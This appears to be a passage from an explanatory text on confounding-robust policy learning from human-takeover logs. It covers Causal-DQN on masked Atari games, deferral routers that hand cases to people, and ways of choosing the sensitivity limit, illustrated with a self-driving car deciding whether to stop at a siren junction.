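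Causal-DQN and three versions of DQN were tested on twelve Atari games with part of the screen masked. In Pong, for example, the learner cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the recordings than they are. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04, while the three versions of DQN averaged between 0.09 and 0.13.

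These games were favourable to the method. Li and colleagues masked areas they thought a player could do without, whereas nothing at the siren junction can replace the siren. The Pong opponent's position also carries over from one frame to the next, so the games don't strictly satisfy the assumption that hidden influences are fresh at each step. Training stopped after a million steps, but the version of DQN that practised on the masked games itself usually began to improve only after three million.

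At the junction, Causal-DQN would wrongly proceed. It bounds the penalty at 14 for proceeding and 86.6 for stopping, because the overseer rarely stopped the car and the algorithm assumes that stopping would have incurred a penalty of 100 on every other approach to the junction. Engineers could prevent this error by specifying in the algorithm that stopping always incurs a penalty of 1. Without such knowledge, worst-case reasoning favours whatever the demonstrator did most often, which in a takeover log is usually what the agent did when nobody corrected it.

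*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the same kind of bound to robots with continuous movements. The method turns the bounds into extra rewards that guide an agent while it practises, so the agent learns from its own practice as well as from the log.

### Deciding when to hand a case to a person

An agent that cannot bound its own risk tightly may still be able to tell that a person would do better. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) jointly trains a router that sends each case to a person or to the algorithm and a policy that decides the cases sent to the algorithm. The log records how well people do with their extra information, so only the algorithm's performance needs a worst-case estimate.

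In their illustration, a hidden coin toss determines which of two treatments is better, and the person picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. Lower scores are better, and the person averages −1.2. Always giving the first treatment appears from the log to score −1.6, but its true score is −1. With L = 4, the correct value here, the worst-case score for that treatment is also −1, so the router correctly sends the case to the person.

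The same comparison works well at the junction. The overseer's average penalty, counting stops and collisions, is 0.635, and engineers can read it directly from the log. These are the limits at which different conclusions become possible:

| Conclusion | Smallest L |
|---|---|
| Proceeding alone could be worse than leaving the decision to the overseer | 1.7 |
| Proceeding alone could be worse than always stopping | 6.4 |
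| The range includes the true collision rate | 58 |

An engineer who badly underestimated the siren's influence and set L at 2 would still keep the overseer. If the overseer's time costs 0.1 per approach, the first threshold rises to 3.0. The result depends on the overseer staying as attentive as before, because the 0.635 figure describes past behaviour.

Gao and Yin tested the method on lending and stroke treatment, using real records but simulated decision-makers. Two of the three decision-makers had limits of about 1.1, and the third had 2.7. The method did best when its limits were correct. When they were too high, it became more cautious but still improved on the baseline. A version that chose which person should receive each case did even better. Gao and Yin also tested the method on real judgements from five people who had labelled sentences as scientific or not, with simulated consequences.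 It again did best over a wide range of limits. These hidden influences were mostly much weaker than the siren's, so the experiments provide little evidence about overseers who act on a cue almost every time.

### Choosing the limit

The correct value of L cannot be determined from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who made the decisions. Few people have an intuition about odds ratios, but a safety driver can estimate how often they would brake on hearing a siren. If the driver says "nine times in ten", the limit at the junction is 58.

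Another approach is to leave out one recorded feature at a time, measure how far the odds change, and ask whether a hidden cue could plausibly matter as much. In the hormone therapy data, Kallus and Zhou found that age and a few other features mattered more, but most changed the odds by no more than about 20 per cent, so they considered limits up to 1.2. At the junction, the hospital sign changes the odds by a factor of 2.3 at most, and with a limit of 2.3 the highest collision rate is 0.68 per cent. The comparison fails here because the overseer ignores the sign and responds to the siren. It is more credible when the recorded features include things people actually act on, such as a pedestrian in the road.

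A small randomised sample provides better evidence. Suppose engineers make the car proceed in 200 simulated approaches, with sirens as common as on the road, and record 10 collisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk runs from 2.4 to 9.0 per cent. To reconcile those figures with the log, L would have to be at least 25, and perhaps as high as 109. The experiment already estimates the risk at this junction, so the estimate of L is mainly useful for other junctions where engineers have logs but no experiment. It applies there only if overseers respond to sirens in a similar way.

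The closed-track siren test described earlier can also be used to estimate L. If the driver brakes in 36 of 40 approaches with a siren, the estimate is again 58, with a range from about 21 to 220. Nobody has to risk a collision, but a driver who knows about the test may listen more carefully than usual.

Randomising the oversight itself is much more dangerous. On a public road, a car that ignored the overseer on 200 approaches would cause about 10 collisions. Engineers could more safely make the car stop at random when nobody has taken over and traffic allows, but that would measure only the drawbacks of stopping, not the risk of proceeding. With a coding agent, they could run a refused command on a copy of the database. This would show whether the command damaged the data, but not that it would have interrupted the three o'clock demonstration.
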